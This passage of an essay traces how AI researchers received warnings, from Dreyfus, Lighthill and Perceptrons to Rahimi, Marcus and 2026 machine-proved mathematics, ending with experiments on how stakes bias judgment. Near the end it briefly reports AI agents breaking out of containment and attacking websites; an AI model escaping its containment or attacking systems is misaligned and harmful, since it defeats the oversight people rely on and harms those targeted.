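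Papert said he was debating only the quality of Dreyfus's arguments, not his conclusions. He had good grounds for dismissing the claim that computers could never do certain things, but limiting the debate this way let him avoid the part of the warning that mattered most to anyone planning research, which was how much longer those things would take. The ten-year deadline for Simon's failed forecasts had passed two months before, and Papert did not use their failure to offer a new estimate.

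Other AI researchers at MIT avoided Dreyfus, who remembered that they did not dare to be seen having lunch with him. Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist who disagreed with Dreyfus's views, recalled eating with him openly to show the others that they should not treat a person that way. Constructing Modern Knowledge's *Why Is A 60-Year-Old AI Argument Suddenly Everywhere?* sides with Papert and attributes part of Dreyfus's present appeal to the idea that he suffered professionally for being right. The harm seems to have been mainly social, since *Hubert Dreyfus* records that MIT had granted him tenure before he left for Berkeley in 1968.

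### The Lighthill report

In Britain, the warning came through the Science Research Council, which paid for most university research. The Council asked Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician from outside AI, for his personal view of the field. He spent two months reading and consulting researchers, including Minsky and John McCarthy, the founder of Stanford's AI laboratory, and then delivered *Artificial Intelligence* (Lighthill, 1972). The Council published it the next year with comments by four other scientists in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), so the first readers saw some of the objections along with the criticism.

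Lighthill divided AI into practical automation, computer models of the nervous system, and robot building. By robots he meant any program or device that mimics human abilities without doing a useful job. He found respectable but disappointing progress in the first two areas. Robot building was supposed to connect them, and he thought it was failing. He singled out one general cause, the failure to recognise the implications of the "combinatorial explosion".

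In chess, with about 30 legal moves at each turn, a program that looks *n* moves ahead must examine 30ⁿ sequences, which is 729 million for six moves. A computer a thousand times faster could look only two moves further ahead, because two more moves multiply the number of sequences by 900. This is why Lighthill wrote that the combinatorial explosion rapidly cancels out gains in computer power. The number of combinations grows in the same way when a program tries to prove a theorem by combining axioms or to plan by combining facts, and each added fact makes the problem worse.

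Programmers limit the explosion with heuristics, rules of thumb for choosing which possibilities a program should ignore. A chess program that considers only the six most promising moves at each turn can look eleven moves ahead by examining 6¹¹, or 363 million, sequences. That is about half as many as it would examine by looking six moves ahead with all 30 possible moves. But somebody has to know which moves are promising. Lighthill concluded that programs succeeded only where people had supplied extensive, detailed knowledge about a narrow problem, and that the intelligence in them was therefore human.

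McCarthy replied in 1974 with his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*. He complained that Lighthill had left out AI's main business, the study of how information and problem solving are structured, whether or not the results helped industry or biology. He said that researchers had known of the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that heuristics were meant to reduce it. That was true, but it didn't show that anyone had heuristics good enough for general problems. McCarthy admitted that some people had been "briefly over-optimistic" on this point. When Lighthill called chess programs disappointing, McCarthy answered that he would lose a £250 bet if they had not improved by 1978, and would then be disappointed too, "though not extremely surprised". He lost the bet that year when David Levy, the Scottish master who had bet against him, beat the best program.

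After defending AI, McCarthy spent much of the review criticising it himself. He used the phrase "look ma, no hands" disease for researchers' habit of programming a computer to do something new and then publishing the result without explaining which mechanism was responsible. Others had invented general schemes of intelligence, believed that any problem would fit into them, and published dates for what computers would achieve. He wished they would express their hopes more cautiously, and he called the whole field only moderately successful.

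Lighthill's warnings proved more accurate than Dreyfus's, partly because he refused to speculate past the end of the century. He reported a general view that no broad system able to learn and to organise a large body of knowledge would appear before 2000, and none did. Respected scientists had written to him in 1972 that the 1980s might bring an all-purpose intelligence with human-scale knowledge, and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. Neither happened by those dates. But Lighthill also described handwriting recognition as "completely out of reach", and American banks had machines reading handwritten digits on cheques within his own 25-year horizon. He also underestimated how much computing speed would help once programmers had learned to prune the search, as computer chess later showed.

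Lighthill even wondered whether men build robots to compensate for being unable to give birth. He called the hypothesis highly uncertain, but saw some evidence for it in how many robots stacked bricks and played games in a child's world. Robot builders explained that their machines couldn't yet cope with anything harder.

### McDermott on naming programs

The sharpest criticism of the 1970s came from within AI. Drew McDermott, a symbolic AI researcher, placed the field on the border of "crackpottery" in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (McDermott, 1976), published in the SIGART newsletter. He described researchers who responded to this charge with wounded dignity in public but were privately proud of exploring weird ideas.

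Among other things, McDermott criticized the way programmers named things. A researcher might call a program's main loop UNDERSTAND and then report that the program understands. *Wishful mnemonics* (2023) quotes McDermott's remedy by way of the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who later took up his phrase for such names. The researcher should call the loop G0034 and see whether anyone still believes that it does some part of understanding. McDermott thought that a researcher who used the flattering name would mislead many people, "most prominently himself". Even with no salary or grant at stake, a programmer can make this mistake by choosing the name before doing the work and then taking it as a description of the result. McDermott closed by expressing his faith that other fields would turn out to have equally bad faults.

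### Expert systems and their upkeep

By the end of the 1970s some insiders had concluded, much as Lighthill had, that programs needed detailed knowledge of their subject. He had praised Dendral, a program that worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements, because its makers had built in so much chemistry. Edward Feigenbaum, one of those makers, became the leading advocate of expert systems, which applied the same method to other specialities and were sold to companies.

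An expert system keeps its knowledge as a list of if-then rules, apart from the program that applies them. Suppose a computer manufacturer uses three rules to check its orders:

1. If the order has a disk drive and no controller, it needs a controller.
2. If the order needs a controller and the cabinet has no free slot, it needs a second cabinet.
3. If the order needs a second cabinet, it needs an extension cable.

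A customer orders a disk drive without a controller, and the cabinet is full. The program compares these facts with the conditions in the rules. Rule 1 applies, so the program adds "needs a controller" to the facts. With that fact added, rule 2 applies, and then rule 3 does. The program prints an order with a controller, a second cabinet and a cable. If the customer asks why the order includes a cable, the program can list the rules it used. This made such systems easier to trust than a program that gave only an answer.

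Then the manufacturer brings out a drive with a controller built in. Rule 1 still applies, because nobody has updated the program to account for built-in controllers, and the customer is charged for three unnecessary parts. A new clerk might have noticed that something was odd, but the program gives no warning because nothing in its rules represents the possibility that they are out of date. Dreyfus's goldenrod example illustrates the same problem. Engineers call such a system brittle, meaning that it works well in the cases its designers foresaw but fails abruptly in others.

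Adding "and the drive has no built-in controller" to rule 1 only works if every drive's description in the catalogue mentions the controller. Another rule may also have relied on the old conclusion, for example to reserve electrical power. The 480 rules in the first release of XCON, DEC's configuration program, form 114,960 pairs. Most pairs do not affect each other, but the person making the change has to know which ones do, and the specialist who supplied the rule may have left the company. DEC's products kept changing, so the rules continually needed this kind of work.

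Governments expected AI to do much more than check orders. In 1982 Japan began a ten-year project to build a "fifth generation" of computers that would reason logically and converse in ordinary language. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, responded in 1983 with the Strategic Computing Initiative, promising a self-driving vehicle and an automated assistant for fighter pilots, among other things. Large companies also set up AI groups.

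### The AAAI-84 panel and the cuts

At the height of this boom, the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) held a panel at its 1984 conference on what might go wrong. McDermott introduced it, and AI Magazine printed the discussion as *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985). He reported deep unease among researchers who had been in AI for more than about four years. He also described a worst case for the next five years, in which the self-driving vehicles fail, the fifth generation goes nowhere, every startup collapses, companies lose interest, and researchers rename their projects because nobody will fund anything called AI. Some people already called this the "AI Winter". McDermott did not think this or even a milder version was very likely, but he wanted the field to discipline itself to prevent it.

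Roger Schank, a Yale researcher who had his own software company, was gloomier. He told the audience about a property developer who planned an industrial park for expert-systems companies and believed that such systems already contained everything a specialist knew. When Schank said that nobody knew how to do that yet, the developer replied, "No, but that's what expert systems are." Schank predicted that big companies would staff AI groups with people who had read a book on the subject, lose patience with the results, and complain to senior Defense Department officials.

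Schank also recalled that his colleague Eugene Charniak had told him ten years earlier that he was promising too much. Schank had replied that the problems were fun and that he thought he could solve them in ten years. "It's been ten years," he said. "I haven't done them."

Ron Ohlander, who spoke for DARPA on the panel, was calmer. He saw a healthy interest in AI across the government and "not a lot of wild-eyed people", and he expected the funding to continue for some time, since programmes usually continued once started. Outside the panel, McCarthy, as president of the association, was asking for more rigour. His message, "We Need Better Standards for Artificial Intelligence Research", appeared in *AI Magazine* Vol. 5 No. 3 (1984).

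Ohlander's forecast held for about three years. In 1987 the mathematician Jacob Schwartz took over DARPA's computing office and cut its AI spending severely. He regarded expert systems as little more than clever programming. He thought the agency should back technologies that were already gaining momentum, and AI did not look to him like the next one. The market for specialised AI computers collapsed at about the same time, and Japan's project ended in 1992 without producing machines that could converse. What happened fell short of McDermott's worst case, since research continued and some companies kept their systems, but it was worse than the milder version, which he had also considered improbable.

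Also in 1987, McDermott gave up an approach he had spent much of his career on. He and others had tried for years to write down common-sense knowledge as axioms from which a program could deduce what to expect. In *A Critique of Pure Reason* he argued, against his own interest, that this effort had made little progress and was unlikely to do much better, because most everyday inference is not deduction. Someone who sees a wet street may conclude that it rained, but this does not follow from the facts, since a street cleaner may have passed.

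The later history of expert systems only partly supports the critics. Grandon Gill tracked down early commercial systems by telephone for his 1995 paper *Early Expert Systems: Where Are They Now?* Between 1987 and 1992, most of them fell into disuse or were abandoned, while about a third continued to thrive. Gill found that most of the losses happened because users did not accept the system, the developers left, the company's priorities changed, or nobody managed the move from development to maintenance, rather than because of poor technical performance or disappointing savings.

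Brittleness therefore explains less of the decline than critics of AI often assume. Some of Gill's causes fit the problem of upkeep, because a rule base that only its writers understand will not last after they leave. Others could have ended the use of any new office software. A third of early buyers still found the technology worth keeping, so it was a disappointment only compared with what they had heard in 1983.

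### Overconfidence or motive

When insiders were wrong about timing, they mostly expected results too early. Simon, Gelernter, Schank and McCarthy all did this, as did the scientists who wrote to Lighthill. Dreyfus and Bar-Hillel deliberately collected failed predictions, so we cannot use these examples to estimate how often insiders were wrong. Still, the insiders who made these forecasts led the field, and it is hard to find equally prominent forecasts from them that put results too late.

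Bar-Hillel attributes the pattern to people judging the remaining work by the rate of progress so far. Suppose a team lists 100 problems it must solve to build a working translator, and solves 80 in the first year. At that rate, the other 20 should take three months. But people usually solve the easy problems first, so the last 20 may take decades. This explanation does not depend on self-interest, since a team with no financial interest in the answer would make the same mistake if it judged this way.

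McCarthy's bet also counts against the idea that insiders were only promoting their field, because people who privately expect to lose do not usually bet £250. Simon's forecast counts against it too, because a cautious promoter would not have included a date that fell while he was still working and could be embarrassed by a failure. This evidence suggests that the two men were sincere, but it does not rule out motivated reasoning, since people can bet on what they wish to be true.

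The critics, who had no stake in AI's success, also overreached. Dreyfus declared whole kinds of ability impossible for digital computers based on about ten years of small programs, and Lighthill dismissed handwriting recognition. Dreyfus may have had an interest in AI's failure, because machines with those abilities would have embarrassed his school of philosophy, as he wrote in a later paper that Papert quotes. Both sides judged the future of AI with too much confidence, and each erred towards the view it already held, which prior belief would produce even without a stake in the outcome.

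Insiders' motives are easier to see in how they treated the people who warned them. MIT's researchers avoided having lunch with Dreyfus, which the technical dispute did not require, and Papert spent far more pages arguing that Dreyfus was incompetent than discussing the missed forecasts. Lighthill also suspected a financial motive. He wrote that scientists who depend on military funds often "close their ranks" and avoid disagreeing in public, in the hope of more money for everyone. The AAAI-84 panel is a counterexample, since it took place in public during a boom in military funding, with a DARPA official on the platform.

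The exchange between Schank and Charniak comes closest to a fair comparison. Both worked in the same part of AI and depended on the same kinds of support, and they were talking to each other rather than to a sponsor. Charniak still saw that the promises were too large, so a stake in the field cannot alone explain Schank's optimism. When Charniak told him that the problems were very hard, Schank answered, "Yes, but they're fun," so enthusiasm may have contributed to his optimism.

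## How neural network researchers received warnings

While Papert was answering Dreyfus, he and Marvin Minsky were preparing a warning about neural networks. Their book *Perceptrons* (1969) dealt with the kind of networks Frank Rosenblatt had built, which competed with symbolic AI for research money. Neural network researchers therefore received their first serious warning as criticism from better-placed rivals, but they led the field by the time the next ones came.

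### What Minsky and Papert proved

People remember the book for the proof that a single-layer perceptron cannot compute "one or the other but not both", also called exclusive-or. The proof comes down to one equation, which applies to larger machines too. If *S*(*a*, *b*) is the weighted sum for inputs *a* and *b*, with 1 for on and 0 for off, then

*S*(1,0) + *S*(0,1) = *S*(0,0) + *S*(1,1)

because each side counts each weight once. Exclusive-or requires both sums on the left to exceed the unit's threshold and neither sum on the right to exceed it, so the two sides could not be equal.

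Adding one unit, called a hidden unit, between the inputs and the output removes the difficulty. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) gives the smallest example. The hidden unit receives both inputs with weight 1 and has a threshold of 1.5, so it fires only when both are on. The output unit has a threshold of 0.5 and receives both inputs with weight 1 and the hidden unit's signal with weight −2. If one input is on, the output unit's sum is 1 and it fires. If both are on, the sum is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 and it does not fire.

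The machine in the book was larger than this. A grid of light sensors fed a layer of units with fixed connections, each of which received signals from only a small part of the image, and an output unit added up their weighted signals. Minsky and Papert proved that such a machine cannot determine whether a figure is in one piece. One example is a long figure that can be altered at the left end, the right end, or both, and is in one piece only if exactly one end has been altered. No unit receives signals from both ends, so the effects of the two alterations on the final sum add up. The four versions then obey the equation above, and no weights can classify all four correctly. They also proved that a perceptron can determine whether the number of lit points is odd or even only if at least one unit receives signals from the entire grid. An ordinary computer program can easily do both tasks.

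### How the theorem became a verdict

Rosenblatt's perceptron had received extravagant publicity. In 1958 the US Navy, which funded the work, showed reporters a simulation. The New York Times wrote that the Navy expected the machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". The simulation judged whether a square was on the left or the right of an image, and was correct in 97 of 100 trials. Olazaran explains that it could not have told squares from triangles in the same positions, because it treated two figures as alike only if they covered much the same part of the image.

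Rosenblatt was more candid in his technical work. His 1962 book listed fifteen open problems, including how to train the connections before the last layer and how to separate a figure from its background, which is closely related to telling whether the figure is in one piece. He wrote that researchers had made little progress on separating figures from backgrounds. Minsky and Papert thus proved theorems about limits that Rosenblatt, the leading insider, had published seven years earlier.

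The two camps disagreed about what to do next. Everyone knew that hidden units would help, but nobody had a dependable way to train them. Rosenblatt's circle wanted to look for one. Minsky and Papert wrote of their "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile". None of their theorems supported this judgement, and they called confirming or rejecting it an important research problem. David Block, a mathematician who had worked with Rosenblatt, complained in a 1970 review that they had mistaken "a temporary handhold" for the finished structure. He added that people can't see whether a newspaper photograph has an odd or even number of dots either, so a model of human perception need not be able to.

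Minsky and Papert were open about their motives. Minsky told Olazaran that neural network researchers had been "trying to get money to build bigger machines" without seeming to get anywhere. Papert wrote in 1988 that "some hostility" lay behind the research for *Perceptrons*, and that he and Minsky were driven partly by seeing funds go to misleading attempts at practical applications. He also complained that AI researchers had used the book as proof that neural networks were universally bad, when more than half of it reported things perceptrons could do.

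According to Olazaran, the wider reading prevailed mainly because hardly anyone was left to dispute it. Bernard Widrow, who had led one of the three main American projects, thought the theorems irrelevant to the more complicated networks his group had studied, but he had already moved on to antennas and telephone systems. The group at the Stanford Research Institute had switched to robotics when its money ran out in 1966. Rosenblatt was still building Tobermory, a perceptron meant to see, hear and speak, but the Navy's research office gave him only small grants and the Pentagon's research agency had chosen symbolic AI. He died in a boating accident in 1971. In 1976, Newell and Simon counted the absence of competing hypotheses as evidence for their own approach, although one competitor had lost its funding. In a later article, Olazaran traced the "official interpretation" of the debate to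 symbolic AI's rise and its need for legitimacy.

Olazaran belongs to a school of sociology that does not explain the end of a scientific dispute by the technical merits of the winning side, but his evidence also fits a less radical explanation. The neural network projects were in trouble by the mid-1960s because they could not train more than one layer, and a funder with no stake could sensibly have put the money elsewhere. The mistake was to conclude that the approach was a dead end because nobody yet knew how to train more layers, and it lasted until backpropagation spread in 1986. The Nobel Committee for Physics attributes the hiatus in funding to Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons*. This probably overstates the book's effect, since two of the three main groups had left the field before it appeared, though Minsky had been making many of the same arguments at conferences for years.

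### Winning and the response to critics

Neural network researchers came to see this history as one in which the doubters had been wrong and had set their work back by years. In *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?* (2022), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave this view as one reason for the overconfidence. Many in the field had heard for decades that neural networks could not do certain things, and had then shown that they could. When they heard that nobody can reliably predict who will commit a crime or do well in a job, they tended to assume that this warning also came from uninformed outsiders who would soon be proved wrong.

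Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that self-interest gives every field a reason to exaggerate, but they thought that many deep learning researchers sincerely believed their predictions. They blamed a shared assumption that any new problem needs only more training examples. Recognising a face and predicting a person's future are different kinds of problem, and success at the first is little evidence of success at the second. They also thought researchers had learned from applications where mistakes do little harm. The makers of a film recommendation system can call the problem solved when it scores well in the laboratory, but a self-driving car has to cope with every rare situation on the road. In a note, they mention a rival view of this history, in which the neglect of neural networks in the 1980s and 1990s was a prudent response to the evidence then available. If that view is right, the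 grievance about that neglect rests on judging past sceptics by what happened later.

In December 2017, Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, accepted a test-of-time award for a paper at NIPS, the field's main conference. In his speech, he said that "machine learning has become alchemy", as the AI news site Synced (2017) reported. Alchemists had produced useful results by trial and error, and Rahimi thought his colleagues were doing the same.

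One of his examples was batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network during training. It works very well, but nobody had established why. Its inventors had suggested that it fixes a problem called internal covariate shift, meaning roughly that each layer has to keep adjusting as the layers before it change. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) calls this speculation and notes that a later paper described the problem as "well-known". *Troubling Trends* also criticises one of its own authors for presenting speculation as explanation, with two quotations from his papers.

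Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, replied within days in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*. He called the comparison insulting and added, "But never mind that: It's wrong!" He argued that inventions usually come before the theory that explains them, as the telescope preceded optics and the steam engine preceded thermodynamics. He likened attacking the field for its lack of theory to criticising James Watt for not being Carnot. He also called such criticism dangerous, because the same attitude had led researchers to abandon neural networks for over ten years even though the networks worked. He compared those researchers, who had preferred methods with mathematical guarantees, to someone who looks for lost keys under the street light.

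That is a good argument against giving up whatever one cannot yet explain, but Rahimi had not proposed doing so. In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), he and Benjamin Recht wrote that by rigour they mostly meant better experiments, and that they wanted "more effort in justification, not less invention". In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi said he didn't think the problem was one of theory. He wanted simple experiments that would let newcomers learn what the experts had picked up by practice. The addendum also withdrew one of the talk's examples, an apparent instability in a training method that was caused by a software bug. The bug rounded a setting of 0.999 up to 1, which led to divisions by zero.

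LeCun responded mainly to the earlier warning that had hurt his field, and much less to Rahimi's. His position at Facebook might explain this, but so might his memory of those ten years, and Rahimi's use of the word "alchemy" also contributed. Rahimi had a stake in deep learning too, since he worked for Google and used the same methods, but he still gave the warning.

### Marcus on what deep learning could not do

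Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, became a persistent critic of deep learning. His *Deep Learning* (2018) set out ten concerns. Seven were warnings about capability: deep learning needed too much data, transferred poorly to new situations, could not handle the nested structure of sentences or open-ended inference, made little use of existing knowledge, did not distinguish causes from correlations, and relied on the world staying stable. The other three were warnings about safety: the networks were opaque, their answers could not be fully trusted, and engineers could not guarantee that systems built on them would work.

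Marcus traced most of these to one weakness, which he had demonstrated in the 1990s. He trained small networks to copy binary numbers from input to output, using only even numbers as examples. The networks then copied even numbers they had never seen, but failed on every odd one. Given 15, for example, a network returned 14. The last binary digit of an even number is always 0, so the networks had never been trained to output a 1 there. A child who learned the rule "give back what you got" would have had no trouble. Marcus concluded that networks can handle cases that fall between their training examples but not cases beyond them.

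Newer systems failed in ways that seemed to fit the warnings. DeepMind's game-playing programs appeared to have learned that tunnelling through the wall is the best way to win at Breakout, but a successor failed when researchers moved the paddle slightly. When Robin Jia and Percy Liang added an irrelevant sentence to each passage in a reading comprehension test, the average accuracy of sixteen models fell from 75 to 36 percent.

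Marcus had a stake in the field. He had argued since 2001 for hybrid systems that combine neural networks with the explicit symbols of older AI, and he had founded a company that Uber bought. Some deep learning researchers also had doubts. Marcus could quote François Chollet of Google, who thought that deep learning had entered "diminishing returns territory" in vision and speech, and Geoffrey Hinton, who had said he was "deeply suspicious" of backpropagation, the method he had helped to make famous.

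By about 2020, optimists and pessimists agreed that deep learning was useful and mostly disagreed about what would happen as networks grew. Optimists thought that reasoning and planning might emerge from more data and computing power, even if nobody understood how. Pessimists thought that an essential idea was missing, and that adding data for each new ability would become prohibitively expensive.

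Marcus took the pessimists' side in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), an essay for the magazine Nautilus. OpenAI researchers had found "scaling laws", regular patterns in how language models get better at predicting text as they grow. Marcus objected that predicting words is different from understanding them, and that the patterns may not continue. He described asking GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, to continue a story in which a thirsty person with a cold has mixed a little grape juice into some cranberry juice. In GPT-3's continuation, the person drinks it and dies. He also pointed to a 2021 contest on NetHack, a game that generates a new dungeon each time, in which a program built on symbols beat the best deep learning entry by three to one.

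Marcus suspected that deep learning's leaders rejected symbols out of "a sort of historical grudge" rather than for scientific reasons. He also reminded readers of these leaders' failed forecasts. In 2016 Hinton had said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years. Marcus wrote that six years later, not one radiologist had been replaced.

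*The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper published by Apple researchers in June 2025, made a related argument about newer models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. The researchers gave these models puzzles that could be made harder step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The models solved small versions, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to zero.

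Critics of the paper replied that the models failed partly because they had to write out the whole answer. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for ten disks and 32,767 for fifteen, and a model that has to list them all may exceed its output limit. Models did much better when asked for a short program that would print the moves. Some of the paper's river-crossing puzzles also had no solution, so failing to solve them was not a mistake. The objection about output limits applies best to the largest puzzles, and it doesn't explain why a model that can state the procedure would make mistakes in following it. Both sides accepted the scores but disagreed about how likely such scores would be if the models could reason, and therefore about the likelihood ratio.

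### The warnings in December 2026

In October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical papers that an unreleased model had produced. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) discusses the release at length. The next month the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis. The original hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann stated in 1859, concerns a function that governs how the prime numbers are spread out. It was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof fills 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that someone asked him at dinner, the night before he heard the news, whether such a proof was still several years away.

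His title mocks a name critics gave language models in 2021 to suggest that they repeat a lot and understand little. The proof also counts against Marcus's more careful claims. In 2012 he wrote that deep learning had "no obvious ways of performing logical inferences", and in 2018 he repeated the passage and said that many of its concerns remained valid. A proof is a chain of logical inferences, and the models could not have copied this one from their training data, because nobody had found it before. Most of Marcus's ten headings contain the words "thus far", and they accurately described the systems of 2018. But he also said that deep learning was not suited to common-sense reasoning, which would need entirely different tools. That has mostly proved wrong as a forecast of what networks could learn to do.

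To his credit, Marcus had named tests in advance. He wanted systems that could answer open-ended questions about any video, answer school science questions that need inference, and carry what they learned from one game to another, as well as a robot that could put up a tent or IKEA shelves from the instructions. Language models passed the school science test long ago. A theorem about prime numbers is no evidence that a robot could pass the assembly test.

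Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing", but stressed that an exceptional mathematician had guided the models for months and that they could not have managed alone. He is right to correct anyone who thinks Alpöge just entered a request and waited, but his point does little to support the older warning about whether such networks could do this kind of reasoning at all.

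Marcus had made a stronger reply the month before. In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) wrote that OpenAI's system might be a real step towards general intelligence or a clever use of Lean with "no generality whatsoever". Lean can check automatically whether a proof is correct, so a developer can have the model try a problem thousands of times and strengthen whatever led to success, a method called reinforcement learning. No program can check in the same way whether a diagnosis was right or a policy wise, so success in mathematics is weaker evidence about medicine or politics than it seems. And since OpenAI had not disclosed its procedure or failure rate, outsiders could not tell how far the method would carry over to other fields.

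Researchers still disagree about whether scaling alone would have been enough. Marcus told Communications of the ACM that his 2022 essay argued that scaling would not lead to general intelligence. Developers have since added reinforcement learning, search through many attempts, and tools such as Lean, which is a symbolic program. He can reasonably say that they stopped relying on scale alone and built something closer to the hybrids he had recommended. His opponents can reply that the network still finds the proof while Lean only checks it, and that he had expected deep learning to be "only a tiny part" of what trustworthy AI would need. To settle this, someone would have to remove the additions one at a time and measure how much ability was left, but the companies that could do so have published little about how their best systems work.

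The warnings about opacity and reliability have held up much better. Nobody can read the proof's 17.4 million lines, so mathematicians accept it because they trust the checker, and they need not trust the model. Users lack that protection when the same model gives advice on a subject that has no checker. This is close to what Marcus meant when he wrote that the answers of deep learning systems "often cannot be fully trusted". Rahimi's complaint also largely stands, since developers still find out what a new model can do mainly by building and testing it.

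Control has become a more serious problem than most of these critics expected. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, counts AI agents that break out of containment and attack websites among the predictions that have come true. Yet in 2018 Marcus wrote that apocalyptic fears still seemed to be "stuff of science fiction", and in 2022 Narayanan and Kapoor called the effort to align a supposedly imminent general AI with human interests a "fanciful goal". These critics had no stake in a lab's success, but they discounted a warning about safety because they were too confident in the warning that existing methods would not produce powerful systems.

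### Whether past success answers the next warning

Deep learning researchers who hear a new warning can point out that earlier ones proved wrong. That record is weaker evidence against the new warning if the approach survived by luck. If eight approaches each face three warnings, and each warning has an even chance of being right, on average one approach will survive all three. Its researchers will remember three warnings that proved wrong, but they were only lucky, and a fourth warning still has an even chance of being right. Few researchers still work on the approaches that failed, so fewer people recall the warnings that were right.

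However, approaches probably do differ in quality, and if so, past success is evidence of future success. If half of them clear any given obstacle with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.3, a new approach has a 60 percent chance of clearing its first obstacle. After three successes, it is very likely to be one of the better ones, and its chance of clearing a fourth is about 88 percent. A researcher who has seen neural networks learn to recognise images, translate, write programs and prove theorems can reasonably be sceptical of claims that they will never learn some other task.

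This calculation assumes that the fourth obstacle is like the first three. Narayanan and Kapoor made the same point when they distinguished the technical barriers that deep learning had overcome from the social ones it now faced. Neural networks lacked data and computing power in the 1980s, and later got both. More computing power will not help much if the facts that decide whether someone commits a crime are missing from the data or have not happened yet. Safety warnings differ even more from the old capability warnings, because a network's success at a hard task does not show that people can control it, and greater ability can make a loss of control more harmful.

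Researchers also tend to forget the work done between a warning and its failure. Minsky and Papert were right about single-layer perceptrons, and the field got past their theorem by training hidden layers. Marcus was right that the language models of 2022 reasoned badly, and developers improved them with methods beyond making them larger. In both cases the critics correctly identified a fault but wrongly predicted that it would last. Anyone who dismissed the whole warning in the belief that critics are always wrong would have had no reason to work on the fault.

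Sceptics about AI danger should also be judged on what they said in the past. Aaronson recalls that twenty years ago he and many of his colleagues in computer science thought an AI takeover within their lifetimes was fantasy, and said there would be plenty of signs first. AI agents would escape from containment and hack websites, and AI would solve major mathematical problems, perhaps even some of the seven Millennium Problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. They said that would be the time to panic. In September 2026 he wrote that these things had happened, and complained that some people respond to each one by saying nobody ever doubted it and naming something else that would change their minds.

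## How a stake in the outcome changes judgment

The history of AI cannot show whether a researcher's job caused their optimism, because people who already believe in an approach are more likely to work on it. Experimenters can avoid this problem by assigning stakes at random. If groups given different stakes then judge the same evidence differently, the stakes must have caused the difference.

### Plaintiffs and defendants

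In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), the economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein and two colleagues used a lawsuit to study how a stake in the outcome changes judgment. A motorcyclist was suing a car driver for $100,000 after an accident. Graduate students were paired, one on each side, and both read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case, knowing that the other had identical pages. Autor's *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006) describes the procedure. The students guessed the judge's award, with a $1 bonus for coming within $5,000, and wrote down what a neutral person would consider fair. They then had 30 minutes to agree on a payment. Every $10,000 in the case was worth one real dollar, and each five minutes without agreement cost both sides $5,000 in legal fees. If they never agreed, the judge's award of $30,560 applied.

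Some pairs learned their roles before they read the file. Others read it, guessed the award and judged what was fair, and only then learned which side they were on. In a review of such experiments, McAdams (1998) reports that 72 percent of pairs settled when they knew their roles first, and 94 percent when they learned them afterwards. In an earlier, similar experiment from 1993, plaintiffs guessed an award that was on average $14,527 higher than defendants did, a gap almost half the size of the award itself.

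All the students in the 1995 experiment had the same money at stake when they bargained, but those who had read the file before learning their roles settled far more often than those who read it afterward. The stake therefore seems to have biased the students mainly while they were reading and forming a view. People who join an AI company and then read the evidence about its methods are in the same position as the students who learned their roles first.

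The effect may be smaller than these figures suggest. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. Pairs who knew their roles beforehand again settled less often, but the difference was much smaller, and a Bayesian analysis of the new data favoured the hypothesis of no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still considered the replication successful, and attributed the remaining difference entirely to participants giving more weight to the legal arguments that helped their own side.

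Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, tested a remedy on 98 business students, using the same case. Without any help, plaintiffs' guesses averaged $21,783 more than defendants', and 65 percent of pairs settled. Other students first read that people in disputes often overlook the weaknesses of their own case, and then listed the weaknesses of theirs. Their guesses differed by only $4,676 on average, and 96 percent of their pairs settled. In earlier work, only telling people about the bias had not helped. Those people expected their opponents to show it but seemed to think they were immune themselves. A company that merely admits to a conflict of interest has probably done little to correct for it.

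### Auditors and hired agents

Lab staff who test their own company's model resemble auditors more than litigants, because their job is to be impartial while someone with a strong preference pays them. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave 139 auditors from a Big Four accounting firm five invented cases in which the accounting rules had no clear answer. Half read that the company under examination had hired them, and half that they worked for an outside investor. Those working for the company approved its accounts 29 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for those working for the investor.

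The client was imaginary and nobody's pay depended on the answer, so the experiment created a weak version of the real conflict. The auditors also had unusual reasons to be careful, because they had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, and the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias". However, when the auditors worked out the correct figures for themselves, the two groups did not differ significantly.

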